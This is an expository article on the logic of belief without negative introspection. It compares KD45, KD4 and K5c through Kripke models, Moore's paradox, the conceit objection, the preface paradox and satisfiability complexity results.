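# Belief without negative introspection: logics and models for agents who may not know what they do not believe

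## What negative introspection says, and which models it rules out

Doxastic logic is the logic of belief, and epistemic logic is the logic of knowledge. Caie's *Doxastic Logic* traces the modern study of belief to a 1962 book by the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, who borrowed his methods from modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. Computer scientists and economists have since adopted the same methods. Much of the work is to determine which general principles suit belief and which suit knowledge, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* counts this among the field's central problems.

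Negative introspection is the principle that an agent who does not believe something believes that she does not believe it. If Ann does not believe that the shop is open, she believes that she does not believe it. Under positive introspection, if Ann believes that the shop is open, she believes that she believes it. The usual logic of belief includes both principles. Negative introspection is a strong requirement because it covers everything an agent does not believe, including things she has never thought about.

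### Worlds and accessibility

In an example from Schwarz's lecture notes *Epistemic Logic*, two cards from a deck of red and black cards lie face down in front of Ava. The cards have four possible colour combinations: both red, both black, red then black, and black then red. Each is a *possible world*, a way things might be that settles every question of interest. Ava sees only the backs of the cards, so she considers all four worlds possible. If she turns over the first card and finds it red, she considers only two of them possible.

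A model of belief consists of a set of worlds, an *accessibility relation* R between them, and a valuation, which specifies the worlds where each basic sentence is true. We write wRv if at world w the agent considers world v possible, meaning that v is compatible with everything she believes at w. Logicians then say that w *sees* v. Economists call the worlds states and write P(w) for the set of states the agent considers possible at w; they call P a *possibility correspondence*. A *frame* is a set of worlds with an accessibility relation but no valuation.

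Bp ("the agent believes p") is true at w exactly when p is true at every world that w sees. So ¬Bp is true at w when w sees at least one world where p is false. This is weaker than B¬p, the belief that p is false. Before Ava turns over a card, she believes neither that the first one is red nor that it isn't. In English, "I don't believe it's red" usually expresses the stronger claim, but negative introspection concerns only the weaker one.

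Since p can be any sentence, it can itself contain B. BBp is true at w exactly when Bp is true at every world accessible from w, and Bp is true at each of those worlds exactly when p is true at every world accessible from it. Beliefs about beliefs at w therefore depend on what is true at the worlds reachable from w in two steps.

### The axioms

Two principles hold in every model of this kind, whatever R is like. The first is the distribution axiom K, B(p → q) → (Bp → Bq), which holds because if p → q and p are both true at every world that w sees, then so is q. The second is the rule of necessitation, which says that if p is a theorem, so is Bp. The rule is sound because a theorem is true at all worlds, including those that w sees.

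The remaining axioms each depend on a condition on R.

| Axiom | Formula | Condition on R |
|---|---|---|
| D (consistency) | Bp → ¬B¬p | Serial: every world sees some world |
| T (truth) | Bp → p | Reflexive: every world sees itself |
| 4 (positive introspection) | Bp → BBp | Transitive: if w sees v and v sees u, then w sees u |
| 5 (negative introspection) | ¬Bp → B¬Bp | Euclidean: if w sees u and w sees v, then u sees v |

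KD45 is named for its axioms, K, D, 4 and 5. According to Caie, most of the literature takes for granted that it is the logic of ideal belief. KD45 leaves out axiom T because even an ideal believer may be wrong about the world. Dropping axiom 5 gives a rival belief logic, KD4. Adding T to axioms K, 4 and 5 gives S5, which many computer scientists and economists use for knowledge.

Saul Kripke began matching formulas with conditions on R, and noticed among other things that axiom 4 corresponds to transitivity. Balbiani and Tinchev (2025), in *Modal definability in Euclidean modal logics*, recount how this work grew within twenty years into its own subject, correspondence theory. In 1975 Henrik Sahlqvist identified a large class of formulas whose matching conditions can be computed. Some formulas, unlike axiom 5, have no matching condition that first-order logic (the ordinary logic of "all"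 and "some") can express. Johan van Benthem and Robert Goldblatt independently found that B¬B¬p → ¬B¬Bp is one of them, although it looks no more complicated than similar formulas.

### Why axiom 5 goes with Euclidean frames

A formula holds on a frame if it is true at every world under every valuation. Axiom 5 holds on a frame exactly when R is Euclidean.

Suppose first that R is Euclidean and that ¬Bp is true at w. Then w sees some world u where p is false. Let v be any world that w sees. Since w sees both v and u, v sees u, so Bp is false at v. Thus ¬Bp is true at every world that w sees, and therefore B¬Bp is true at w.

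Now suppose that R is not Euclidean. Then there are worlds w, u and v such that w sees u and w sees v, but u does not see v. Choose the valuation that makes p false at v and true everywhere else. Bp is false at w, because w sees v. Bp is true at u, because u does not see the only world where p fails. Since w sees u, B¬Bp is false at w, and axiom 5 fails there. ∎

The second half of the proof also shows what it means for negative introspection to fail. At w the agent leaves p open, but she considers possible a world, u, at which she believes p. Her beliefs therefore don't rule out that she believes p.

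The Euclidean condition does not require u and v to be different, so if w sees u, then u sees u. Every world that the agent considers possible therefore sees itself, a property called *shift-reflexivity*. This property corresponds to the formula B(Bp → p), called *conceit*, which says that the agent believes that if she believes p, then p is true. Conceit also follows directly from axiom 5. If the agent believes p, she also believes the weaker claim Bp → p. If she does not believe p, then by axiom 5 she believes ¬Bp, and so she again believes Bp → p. An agent who satisfies axiom 5 therefore cannot consider it possible that any of her beliefs is false, even though some of them may be.

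### The shape of a KD45 model

Under the axioms of KD45, if C is the set of worlds that a world w sees, then every world in C also sees exactly the worlds in C. Seriality ensures that C is not empty. Let v be any world in C. By transitivity, w sees every world v sees, so v sees nothing outside C. By the Euclidean condition, v sees every world w sees, so v sees all of C.

Such a set is a *cluster*. The starting world w may lie inside or outside its cluster, and if it lies outside, the agent's beliefs can be false. Suppose Ava is convinced, whatever cards she has in front of her, that the first one is red. Then all four worlds have arrows to the two worlds where it is red, and none has an arrow to the other two. If the first card is black, the actual world lies outside the cluster and her belief is false. *True Lies* (2016) calls the two worlds where the first card is black "unreachable states",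 each with arrows into exactly one cluster.

Bjorndahl and Özgün (2016), in *Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief*, define a *brush* as a cluster together with all the worlds that see it. They prove that every KD45 frame consists of separate brushes, with no arrows between them. They also note that KD45 is complete for *pins*, which are brushes with exactly one world outside the cluster, so any formula not provable in KD45 fails in some pin. Every world in a brush sees the whole cluster and nothing else, so the set of worlds and the choice of cluster determine the brush. There are therefore 2ⁿ − 1 possible brushes on n labelled worlds, one for each non-empty set of worlds that can be the cluster.

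The worlds accessible from each world in the cluster are the same as those accessible from the actual world, so the agent has the same beliefs at every world she considers possible as she has at the actual one. BBp is then equivalent to Bp, and B¬Bp to ¬Bp, so a single agent's beliefs about her own beliefs add no information to the beliefs themselves. A model in which someone is unsure what she believes needs a different kind of frame.

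This simplicity also makes the logic easy to compute with, which helps to explain its popularity. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) compares how hard it is to decide whether a formula can be true in some model. For one agent in KD45, the problem is NP-complete, as it is for propositional logic. For K and S4 (the logic of K, T and 4), which lack axiom 5, it is PSPACE-complete even with one agent, and PSPACE contains NP.

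This shape requires axiom 4 as well as axiom 5. Balbiani and Tinchev describe what a Euclidean frame looks like from a single world when R need not be transitive. The worlds reachable from the starting world still form a cluster in which every world sees every world, but the starting world may see only part of it. Let w see only u, let u and v both see u and v, and let p be true at u alone. At w the agent believes p. At u, the only world she considers possible at w, she does not believe p, because u sees v. So at w she believes p and also believes that she does not believe it. This frame is serial and Euclidean, so axiom 5 is valid on it, which shows that negative introspection alone does not guarantee that an agent is right about what she believes.

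### A three-world model in which the axiom fails

The following model satisfies consistency and positive introspection but not the Euclidean condition. Worlds u and v are accessible from both w and u, while only v is accessible from v. The sentence p is true only at v.

| World | Sees | p | Bp | B¬Bp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | u, v | false | false | false |
| u | u, v | false | false | false |
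| v | v | true | true | false |

Every world sees at least one world, so R is serial. It is also transitive, since chains of arrows from w or u lead only to u and v, and chains from v lead only to v. But R is not Euclidean, because w sees both v and u while v does not see u.

At w the agent does not believe p, because she considers u possible and p is false there. She would believe that she does not believe p only if ¬Bp were true at both u and v. It is true at u, but at v she considers only v possible, and p is true there, so at v she does believe p. Hence ¬Bp and ¬B¬Bp are both true at w, and axiom 5 fails.

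She has no false belief about what she believes. At w she doesn't believe that she believes p either, since Bp is false at u, so she has no view on whether she believes p. The failure doesn't depend on a mistake about anything else. If we remove w, the two remaining worlds still refute axiom 5 at u, even though every world is now accessible from itself and every belief is true. Including w allows her to have false beliefs. For example, if another sentence q is true at u and v but false at w, she falsely believes q at w.

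Adding an arrow from v to u would make the axiom hold. The result would be a pin, with u and v in a cluster and w outside it. The agent would no longer believe p at v, so she would no longer consider it possible that she believes p.

### Three principles that people run together

The name "negative introspection" covers at least three formulas, and an argument against one of them may leave the others alone.

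- Negative introspection for belief: ¬Bp → B¬Bp
- Strong negative introspection: ¬Bp → K¬Bp
- Negative introspection for knowledge: ¬Kp → K¬Kp

Here K is the knowledge operator. It works like B, with an accessibility relation of its own, but whatever the agent knows is true. (The letter also names the distribution axiom; context separates the two.)

Strong negative introspection implies the version for belief as long as the agent believes whatever she knows. The converse fails in a model with two worlds, x and y, where p is true only at y. At x her beliefs leave only x possible, and at y only y, but at both worlds her knowledge rules out neither. At x she does not believe p, and she correctly believes that she does not. But she doesn't know it, because her knowledge does not rule out y, where she believes p. Bjorndahl and Özgün list the strong version separately from axiom 5, and Schwarz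 treats it as a principle about how knowledge and belief interact. Schwarz's classification seems right, since the strong version credits the agent with knowledge of what she does not believe, while the ordinary version concerns only how her beliefs relate to one another.

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues call negative introspection for knowledge the most debatable of the S5 axioms. Schwarz reports that philosophers almost universally reject it, chiefly because someone who falsely believes something does not know it but usually thinks she does. That argument relies on knowledge being true, so it does not carry over to belief, and denying ¬Bp → B¬Bp requires a separate reason. Schwarz notes that many logicians who reject the principle for knowledge accept it for belief.

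### Truth and negative introspection together give a partition

Economists often write K for any belief that cannot be false, and in that setting the versions for knowledge and for belief are equivalent. Axiom 5 is also much stronger when combined with T, because R must then be reflexive as well as Euclidean.

If w sees v, then since w also sees itself, v sees w by the Euclidean condition. So R is symmetric. If w sees v and v sees u, then v also sees w by symmetry, and since v sees both w and u, w sees u by the Euclidean condition. So R is transitive. A relation that is reflexive, symmetric and transitive is an *equivalence relation*. It divides the worlds into separate cells, and each world sees exactly the worlds in its own cell. A model with such a relation is a *partition model*. Transitivity gives positive introspection, so axiom 4 is redundant in S5.

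Ava's cards fit the pattern when she looks at them and makes no mistakes. Before she turns over a card, all four worlds form one cell. After she looks at the first card, there are two cells of two worlds each, one for red and one for black. After the second card, each world is its own cell. At every stage, if she does not know something, she knows that she does not know it.

Without axiom 5, the cells can overlap. In the three-world model with w removed, P(u) is {u, v} and P(v) is {v}. The two sets share v but are not equal, which cannot happen in a partition.

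### Common belief

With several agents, each has her own accessibility relation. A group has *common belief* in p when everyone in it believes p, everyone believes that everyone believes p, and so on without end. No finite formula built from the individual operators expresses this, but we can define it using the accessibility relations. Call a world reachable from w if one can get there in one or more steps, each following the relation of some member of the group, possibly a different member each time. The group has common belief in p at w exactly when p is true at every world reachable from w.

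One step covers what each member believes, and two steps cover what each believes that each believes. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues show how far the steps can lead with an example about knowledge, where the definition is the same. A message takes either no time or one second to arrive, and both parties know this. Suppose it is sent and received at time 0. The receiver knows only when it arrived, so he considers it possible that it left at −1. In that world the sender knows only when it left, so she considers it possible that it also arrived at −1. If it did, the receiver would consider it possible that it left at −2. The chain never stops, so it is not common knowledge that the message left at or after any particular time, however early.

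Common belief always satisfies positive introspection, because a chain of steps followed by another chain is also a chain. It does not always satisfy axiom 5, even when each group member's belief does.

### Ideal believers and others

Caie separates three readings of a logic of belief. It may describe the beliefs that actual agents have, those of an idealised agent, or those an agent must have to be rational. On the reading about ideal agents, Caie argues, there is no deep question whether KD45 is the correct logic, because each set of axioms defines a different idealisation and one picks whichever suits the purpose. On the other two readings, it is a real question whether axiom 5 is true. The correct logic on these readings can also differ from the logic of an ideal agent. An ideal agent would presumably believe that she is ideal, but it would be odd to require the same of a rational person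 who isn't.

The agent is idealised even without axiom 5. By necessitation she believes every logical truth, and by axiom K she believes everything that follows from her beliefs. This is called *logical omniscience*. van Ditmarsch and colleagues point out that a logically omniscient agent who knows today's date and the rules of the calendar must also know what day of the week 26 July 5018 falls on. One way to make this less absurd is to read B as *implicit* belief, which Schwarz understands as whatever follows from an agent's beliefs, whether or not she has worked it out.

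A non-ideal agent might therefore miss consequences of her beliefs, hold beliefs that contradict each other, or be wrong or undecided about what she believes. These failings are largely independent of one another. The agent at w in the three-world model is logically omniscient, her beliefs are consistent, and whenever she believes something, she believes that she believes it. But she lacks a belief in p without believing that she lacks it, and she could not deduce that she lacks it from what she believes.

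## Deleting the axiom: the logic KD4 and its weaker relative K5c

Deleting axiom 5 from KD45 leaves KD4. An agent who satisfies KD4 has consistent beliefs and believes that she has each of them, but she may lack a belief without believing that she lacks it. Caie states the completeness theorem that a formula is provable in KD4 exactly when it is true at every world of every serial and transitive model. The three-world model in the last section is serial and transitive, but axiom 5 fails in it, so axiom 5 is not provable in KD4. According to Rieger (2015), in *Moore's Paradox, Introspection and Doxastic Logic*, Hintikka's 1962 book used a logic equivalent to KD4, so the modern logic of belief started without negative introspection.

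If we can drop axiom 5, perhaps we can drop axiom 4 too. Páez (2020), in *Moore's Paradox and the Logic of Belief*, points out that it is not absurd to say that Mary believes it is raining but does not believe that she believes it. Having a belief and having a belief about that belief are different states, and the first may occur without the second. To decide which axioms a logic of belief should keep, Hintikka, Rieger and Páez all use the same test, a puzzle that G. E. Moore raised in the 1940s.

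### Moore's paradox

The sentence "It is raining, but I do not believe that it is raining" could easily be true, since it often rains without people believing that it does. The same thought raises no problem when it is about another person ("it is raining, but he does not believe it") or about the past ("it was raining, but I did not believe it"). Yet something is clearly wrong with believing the original sentence.

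Moore's paradox has two versions. In the *omissive* version, p ∧ ¬Bp, p is true but the agent does not believe it. In the *commissive* version, p ∧ B¬p, p is true but she believes it is false. Hintikka's solution was that p ∧ ¬Bp is consistent but B(p ∧ ¬Bp) is not, so the sentence can be true but the agent cannot believe it. The solution does not depend on the word "I", because the contradiction arises whoever the agent is.

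In KD4 the contradiction takes a few steps:

1. Suppose B(p ∧ ¬Bp).
2. The agent believes whatever follows from her beliefs, so Bp and B¬Bp.
3. From Bp, axiom 4 gives BBp.
4. From BBp, axiom D gives ¬B¬Bp, which contradicts step 2.

The commissive version reduces to the omissive one. Suppose B(p ∧ B¬p). Then Bp and BB¬p. By necessitation, the agent believes every instance of axiom D, including B¬p → ¬Bp. Since she believes B¬p, she also believes ¬Bp. So she believes p ∧ ¬Bp, which is impossible in KD4.

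Axiom D alone does not rule out believing p ∧ ¬Bp or p ∧ B¬p. *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Yamada 2026) gives a model with two worlds, w and u, each of which sees only the other, where p is true only at u. At u the agent considers only w possible, so she believes ¬p and does not believe p. At w she considers only u possible, so she believes both p ∧ ¬Bp and p ∧ B¬p. The model is serial, so her beliefs are consistent at each world.

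KD allows an agent to believe any sentence that can be true. Yamada's proof takes a world where the sentence is true and adds a new world from which only that world is accessible. The agent believes the sentence at the new world. So if Moorean beliefs are irrational, KD is too weak to be a logic of rational belief.

Adding axiom 5 to KD excludes the commissive belief but not the omissive one. In the last section's model that is Euclidean but not transitive, the agent at w believes p and also believes that she does not believe it. Yamada uses this model to show that the omissive belief is possible in KD5. The commissive belief is impossible because KD5 proves BBp → Bp. Axiom D gives BBp → ¬B¬Bp, and the contrapositive of axiom 5 gives ¬B¬Bp → Bp. An agent with BB¬p therefore has B¬p, which is inconsistent with Bp. Since KD4 excludes both beliefs without axiom 5, and KD5 still allows the omissive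 one, negative introspection is neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding Moore's paradox.

### How weak can the logic be?

Axiom 4 avoids the paradox, but Rieger doubts that it explains what is wrong with a Moorean belief. The belief looks irrational, whereas poor introspection seems more like poor eyesight. Perhaps a weaker axiom that is more plausibly a principle of rationality would also avoid the paradox.

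The most direct approach is to adopt an axiom that rules out Moorean beliefs, those of the form p ∧ ¬Bp. An agent believes p ∧ ¬Bp exactly when Bp and B¬Bp are both true, so the axiom can be written B¬Bp → ¬Bp. This is the converse of axiom 5, which Rieger labels 5c and calls negative infallibility. An agent who satisfies 5c may fail to notice that she lacks a belief, but when she believes that she lacks one, she is right. Raymond Smullyan called agents who violate the axiom "peculiar".

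Adding 5c to K gives the logic K5c. The name has no D because 5c already implies axiom D. An agent with inconsistent beliefs would believe everything, including both p and ¬Bp, and 5c forbids that combination.

Rieger compares five axioms that one might add to KD. One of them, 4c, is the converse of axiom 4. Another, Ncm, short for "no commissive Moore", rules out the commissive belief directly.

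| Axiom | Formula | Condition on R |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Bp → BBp | Transitive: w sees everything that any world it sees can see |
| 4c | BBp → Bp | Dense: if w sees v, then w sees some u that sees v |
| 5 | ¬Bp → B¬Bp | Euclidean: if w sees u and v, then u sees v |
| 5c | B¬Bp → ¬Bp | Every w sees some v such that w sees everything v sees |
| Ncm | Bp → ¬BB¬p | Every w sees some v that it can also reach in two steps |

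The condition for 5c is a weak form of transitivity. Transitivity requires w to see everything that is visible from each world it sees, while 5c requires this for at least one such world, v. This is enough to exclude the Moorean belief. If the agent believes p at w, then p is true at every world that v sees, because w sees those worlds too. So she also believes p at v, and since she considers v possible at w, she cannot believe at w that she does not believe p. In a serial and transitive model, w sees at least one world, and every world it sees meets the condition on v, so KD4 contains K5c.

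KD4 proves 5c, so a KD4 agent is never wrong in thinking that she lacks a belief. It does not prove 4c, so she can be wrong in thinking that she has one. For example, let w see u and v, let u see only v, let v see only itself, and let p be true at v alone. This model is serial and transitive. At w the agent does not believe p, because she considers u possible. But she believes p at both u and v, so at w she believes that she believes p.

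Rieger counts ten distinct logics obtained by adding some of the five axioms to KD. The number should be nine, because adding 5 and 5c together gives KD45, which Rieger lists separately. If Bp holds, then 5c gives ¬B¬Bp, and axiom 5 applied to that gives B¬B¬Bp. The agent also believes the contrapositive of axiom 5, ¬B¬Bp → Bp, so BBp follows, as axiom 4 requires. Conversely, KD45 contains 5c because KD4 does.

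| Added to KD | Excludes belief in p ∧ ¬Bp | Excludes belief in p ∧ B¬p | Proves conceit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (KD) | no | no | no |
| Ncm | no | yes | no |
| 4c | no | yes | no |
| 5 (KD5) | no | yes | yes |
| 5c (K5c) | yes | yes | no |
| 4c and 5c | yes | yes | no |
| 4 (KD4) | yes | yes | no |
| 4 and 4c | yes | yes | no |
| 4 and 5 (KD45) | yes | yes | yes |

Every logic that excludes the omissive belief also excludes the commissive one, for the reason given above, but some logics exclude only the commissive belief. Jane Heal's 1994 solution to the paradox, based on a version of 4c, deals only with the commissive belief, as Mitchell Green and John Williams objected. Rieger reaches the same conclusion by comparing the logics.

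### Why nothing weaker than K5c will do

Other sentences might cause the same trouble as Moore's two. Rieger calls a sentence *a* Moorean if *a* is consistent in KD but KD proves ¬(*a* ∧ B*a*), so that *a* cannot be true while the agent believes it. The paper's main theorem is that a logic extending KD excludes belief in every Moorean sentence if and only if it contains K5c. A logic can exclude belief in one Moorean sentence without containing K5c, as KD with Ncm does.

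To prove that K5c is strong enough, let a be any Moorean sentence and suppose Ba.

1. Since a and Ba cannot both be true, a → ¬Ba is a theorem.
2. By necessitation the agent believes this theorem, and she believes a, so she believes ¬Ba.
3. By 5c, B¬Ba implies ¬Ba, which contradicts the supposition.

So ¬Ba is a theorem of K5c. ∎

Conversely, the sentence p ∧ ¬Bp is Moorean, so a logic that excludes belief in Moorean sentences proves ¬(Bp ∧ B¬Bp), which is 5c.

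A result of Yamada's helps explain why such a small axiom covers so many cases. If a sentence a cannot be true while the agent believes it, then a is equivalent to a ∧ ¬Ba. Every Moorean sentence is therefore equivalent to an omissive Moore sentence about itself, so any axiom that excludes every omissive Moore sentence excludes every Moorean sentence.

Some sentences look Moorean but are not. Suppose Ann believes that a prize is behind one of two doors, but does not believe of either door that the prize is behind it. Let p be the claim that it is behind the first door, and q the claim that it is behind the second. Ann can then believe (p ∧ ¬Bp) ∨ (q ∧ ¬Bq), which means that wherever the prize is, she does not believe it is there. Yamada shows that this disjunction of Moore sentences is believable even in S5, where all beliefs are true, although neither disjunct is believable on its own.

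Rieger takes the theorem to justify 5c without any appeal to introspection. Anyone who believes a Moorean sentence has a false belief, as a matter of logic, and rational agents should avoid false beliefs. On this view, 5c is itself a principle of rationality, and introspection has nothing to do with the paradox.

That last step seems too strong. At w in Yamada's two-world model, the agent believes p and also believes that she does not believe p. These beliefs are consistent with each other and with everything else she believes, because her mistake is about herself. To discover the mistake by reasoning, she would need some access to the fact that she believes p. The theorem shows that she needs less access than axiom 4 provides, but 5c still requires her beliefs about her own mind to be accurate in one respect.

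Páez reaches the same axiom by a different argument. Hintikka defined "compatible with everything she believes" so that a state of affairs counts as compatible only if all her beliefs could be true in it while she still held them. Páez sees no reason to require that she still hold them. If Mary believes that it is raining, her belief is compatible with a situation in which it is raining and she does not believe it. Dropping the requirement removes the support for axiom 4, which Páez replaces with Bp → ¬B¬Bp, the contrapositive of 5c. Páez considers it ad hoc just to add the denial of Moorean belief to KD, but the axiom that results from the new definition is equivalent to that denial.

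Both authors also find the same gap in Hintikka's case for axiom 4. Hintikka refused to defend it by introspection and relied instead on the inconsistency of Moorean beliefs. But 5c is enough to explain that inconsistency, so the argument does not support anything stronger. Because K5c makes fewer assumptions than KD4, the case for KD4 needs support other than Moore's paradox.

### Conceit and accuracy

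KD45 also passes Moore's test, so the case against it needs a separate argument. Rieger's argument starts from conceit, B(Bp → p), which follows from axiom 5, as the last section showed.

Smullyan named the property, and Rieger agrees that it is unattractive. The ideal agent of these logics can have false beliefs, and ideally she should be aware of this. A conceited agent instead believes that if she believes something, it is true.

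The name "conceit" makes the formula sound worse than it is. If the agent believes p, then even in KD she believes Bp → p, because it follows from p, whatever she thinks of her own reliability. Conceit adds something only when she does not believe p. A KD45 agent then believes the conditional because negative introspection leads her to believe that its antecedent, Bp, is false, not because she is vain.

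The philosopher Peter Milne raised a more exact objection in 1993, when he proposed two conditions on a logic of belief. A logic is *positively accurate* if a is a theorem whenever Ba is, and *negatively accurate* if ¬a is a theorem whenever ¬Ba is. The first condition means that logic alone commits the agent to believing only truths of logic. The second means that logic alone rules out believing only what is inconsistent. Milne showed that KD meets both conditions and KD45 meets neither, and concluded that KD45 was "much too strong".

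Rieger accepts only the first condition. Moore's paradox is a reason to reject the second, since ¬B(p ∧ ¬Bp) should be a theorem even though p ∧ ¬Bp is consistent. Any logic that passes Moore's test is therefore negatively inaccurate, and Milne later told Rieger that he no longer held the second condition. Positive accuracy separates KD45 from its rivals, because KD45 proves B(Bp → p) but not Bp → p, which is axiom T.

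KD4 and K5c are both positively accurate. Suppose a is not a theorem. Then a is false at some world w in some model. Add a new world that sees w and everything w sees. No old world sees the new one, so the old worlds are unaffected and a is still false at w. Hence Ba is false at the new world. The enlarged model also satisfies the conditions on R. If the old relation was transitive, so is the new one. For 5c, the new world must see some world whose successors it also sees, and w is such a world. So Ba is not a theorem either.

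The construction fails for KD45 because the new world sees w, so the Euclidean condition would require w to see itself. But if a is the formula Bp → p, the agent falsely believes p at w, so w cannot see itself.

How much this counts against KD45 depends on what the logic is for. If it is meant to describe an ideal agent, she may well have some contingent beliefs about herself. But if it is meant to capture what rationality requires of everyone, as in Rieger's project, the objection is serious, because KD45 then requires all rational agents to believe something that may be false and for which they may have no evidence.

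An agent can lack conceit without being modest. A KD4 agent can leave open that one of her beliefs is false. In the model where she wrongly believes that she believes p, she considers u possible, and at u she believes p although p is false. But she cannot believe of any particular p that she believes it and it is false, because Bp ∧ ¬p is a commissive Moore sentence about ¬p.

She might still believe that some belief of hers is false. Dekker (2024), in *KD45 with Propositional Quantifiers*, calls the assumption that it is rational to believe this "epistemic modesty", and adopts Christopher Steinsvold's formula for it, B∃p(Bp ∧ ¬p). If p ranges over all sets of worlds, the formula is true at w exactly when no world that w sees can see itself. That never happens in a KD45 model. It can happen in a KD4 model, but only if there are infinitely many worlds, for example when the worlds are the natural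 numbers and each number sees all the larger ones. In a finite serial model, any path of arrows from w eventually returns to a world it has already visited, and by transitivity that world sees itself and w sees it.

A defender of KD45 can also change the models. Steinsvold gave two other semantics for the language with quantifiers over propositions, and Dekker proved an extension of KD45 sound and complete for both. Conceit does not depend on axiom 5, since common belief in a group can satisfy conceit while violating the axiom.

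### The limits of K5c

Rieger does not claim that K5c is the one true logic of belief, and gives reasons for thinking it both too strong and too weak.

It may be too strong because of the preface paradox. An author believes each claim in her book. She also knows that books like hers always contain mistakes, so she writes in the preface that at least one of her claims is false, which seems reasonable. But by axiom K and necessitation she believes the conjunction of all her claims, and by axiom D she cannot also believe that the conjunction is false. Every logic in the table, including KD, rules out this combination of beliefs, so the problem is not special to K5c. It probably comes from the principle that an agent who believes p and believes q also believes p ∧ q.

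The preface paradox is also a problem for the justification of 5c. Rieger argues that a Moorean belief is irrational because it guarantees that the agent has a false belief, but the preface's author is also guaranteed to have one and does not seem irrational. The cases differ because no particular belief of the author's has to be false, while the Moorean belief is itself the false one, and the agent can prove by logic alone that anyone who holds it is mistaken. A principle against beliefs of that kind is compatible with the preface paradox, though it is narrower than the rule that rational agents must avoid any guarantee of error.

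However, K5c allows some beliefs that seem almost as odd as Moore's. The philosopher Roy Sorensen discussed iterated cases such as "It is raining, but I do not believe that I believe it is raining", or p ∧ ¬BBp. KD4 excludes belief in this sentence. If the agent believes it, she believes p, so two applications of axiom 4 give BBp and then BBBp. But she also believes ¬BBp, and axiom D rules out believing both BBp and ¬BBp.

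A small model shows that K5c does not exclude it:

| World | Sees | p | Bp | BBp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | w, u | true | true | false |
| u | v | true | false | false |
| v | v | false | false | false |

The model satisfies the condition for 5c because w and v see themselves, and u sees v, which sees only v. At w the agent considers w and u possible, and p ∧ ¬BBp is true at both, so she believes it. Her belief is true because w is the actual world. Since the sentence can be true while she believes it, it is not Moorean in Rieger's sense, and an argument from avoiding false belief has no force against believing it.

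Páez discusses a sentence that is easy to confuse with this one: "I believe that p, but I do not believe that I believe it", or Bp ∧ ¬BBp. This is an ordinary omissive Moore sentence with Bp in place of p, so K5c does exclude belief in it. At w the sentence is true of the agent, but she does not believe it.

The choice between KD4 and K5c depends largely on whether the iterated case, believing p ∧ ¬BBp, is irrational. If it is, 5c is too weak to rule it out, but axiom 4 is strong enough. Calling the belief irrational, however, then requires appealing to a duty to keep track of one's own beliefs, which is the kind of justification that Hintikka and Rieger both wanted to avoid.

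### The computational price

KD4 and K5c both give the agent less introspection than KD45 does, but they are harder to compute with. The *satisfiability problem* for a logic is to decide whether a given formula is true at some world of some model of that logic. A formula is a theorem exactly when its negation is not satisfiable, so a method for deciding either satisfiability or theoremhood also decides the other.

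A problem is in NP if every yes answer has a proof that a computer can check in a number of steps polynomial in the length of the input. It is in PSPACE if a computer can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. The complete problems for a class are the hardest ones in it.

As mentioned in the last section, satisfiability is NP-complete for KD45 and PSPACE-complete for K and S4. Halpern and Rêgo (2018), in *Characterizing the NP-PSPACE Gap in the Satisfiability Problem for Modal Logic*, trace the difference to axiom 5. Among the single-agent logics formed by adding some of D, T, 4 and 5 to K, satisfiability is NP-complete for those with axiom 5 and PSPACE-complete for those without it, including KD4.

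The proof for logics with axiom 5 relies on the model shape described in the last section, a starting world that sees some or all of a cluster. Achilleos (2016), in *The Completeness Problem for Modal Logic*, calls such models *flat* and shows that every model with axiom 5 is equivalent, from any chosen world, to a flat one.

Halpern and Rêgo then make the flat model small:

1. Take a formula that is true at the starting world, and list its parts of the form Bq.
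2. For each Bq that is false at the starting world, keep one world that it sees where q is false.
3. If axiom 4 is missing, Bq may be true at the starting world while BBq is false. For each such part whose BBq also occurs in the formula, keep one world elsewhere in the cluster where q is false.
4. Delete the other worlds, apart from the starting world and, where axiom D requires it, one world for it to see.

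The formula is still true at the starting world. All worlds in the cluster see the same worlds, so a single witness where q is false makes Bq false everywhere in the cluster. The number of witnesses cannot exceed the number of parts of the formula, so the model has no more worlds than the formula has symbols. To show that a formula is satisfiable, we can write down such a model and check it, which takes polynomial time.

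Without axiom 5, different worlds in the model can see different worlds, and one witness no longer serves for all. A short formula can then force a very large model. Take basic sentences p₁ to pₙ and a marker for each of the levels from 0 to n. In KD4 one can write a formula with these requirements:

- The starting world is at level 0, and no world is at two levels.
- Each world at a level i below n sees one world at level i + 1 where pᵢ₊₁ is true and another where it is false.
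- Once a level has fixed the truth value of a sentence, that value stays the same at every world visible from there.

Since R is transitive, a single B applies these requirements to all later worlds, so the formula stays short. But the worlds branch in two at every level, so level n must contain a separate world for each combination of truth values, 2ⁿ in all, which is more than a million when n = 20.

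No flat model satisfies the formula. Each world would have to see only worlds where p₁ has the same truth value, but in a cluster, worlds where p₁ is true see the same worlds as those where it is false.

In 1977 Richard Ladner used branching models to encode statements such as "for every value of p₁ there is a value of p₂ such that…", whose truth is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. Satisfiability is therefore at least as hard as that problem. It is no harder than PSPACE, because a program can search the tree one branch at a time and reuse its memory. Ladner's lower bound holds for every logic between K and S4, including K5c, because 5c is an instance of axiom T with ¬Bp in place of p. So replacing axiom 4 with something weaker does not make the problem easier.

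Halpern and Rêgo also recall an earlier explanation of the gap by Moshe Vardi, who found that the problem drops from PSPACE-complete to NP-complete if one gives up the principle Bp ∧ Bq → B(p ∧ q). The same principle causes trouble in the preface paradox, so anyone modeling the modest author has both a computational and a philosophical reason to look at logics weaker than K.

The advantage of axiom 5 disappears when there is more than one agent. Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2022), in *Complexity through Translations for Modal Logic with Recursion*, report that with two or more agents satisfiability is PSPACE-complete for every combination of D, T, 4 and 5, a result that goes back to Halpern and Yoram Moses. Each agent still has her own clusters, but different agents' clusters can overlap. If Ann considers two worlds possible, she has the same beliefs at both, but Bob may have different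 beliefs at each. Alternating between Ann's arrows and Bob's therefore produces the branching that axiom 5 prevents for one agent. Adding an operator for common knowledge makes satisfiability EXPTIME-complete, with or without axiom 5.

### What this means for bounded agents

A natural reason for dropping axiom 5 is that it requires too much of a limited mind. KD4 removes that requirement, but the complexity results suggest that this does not leave the agent with less work to do.

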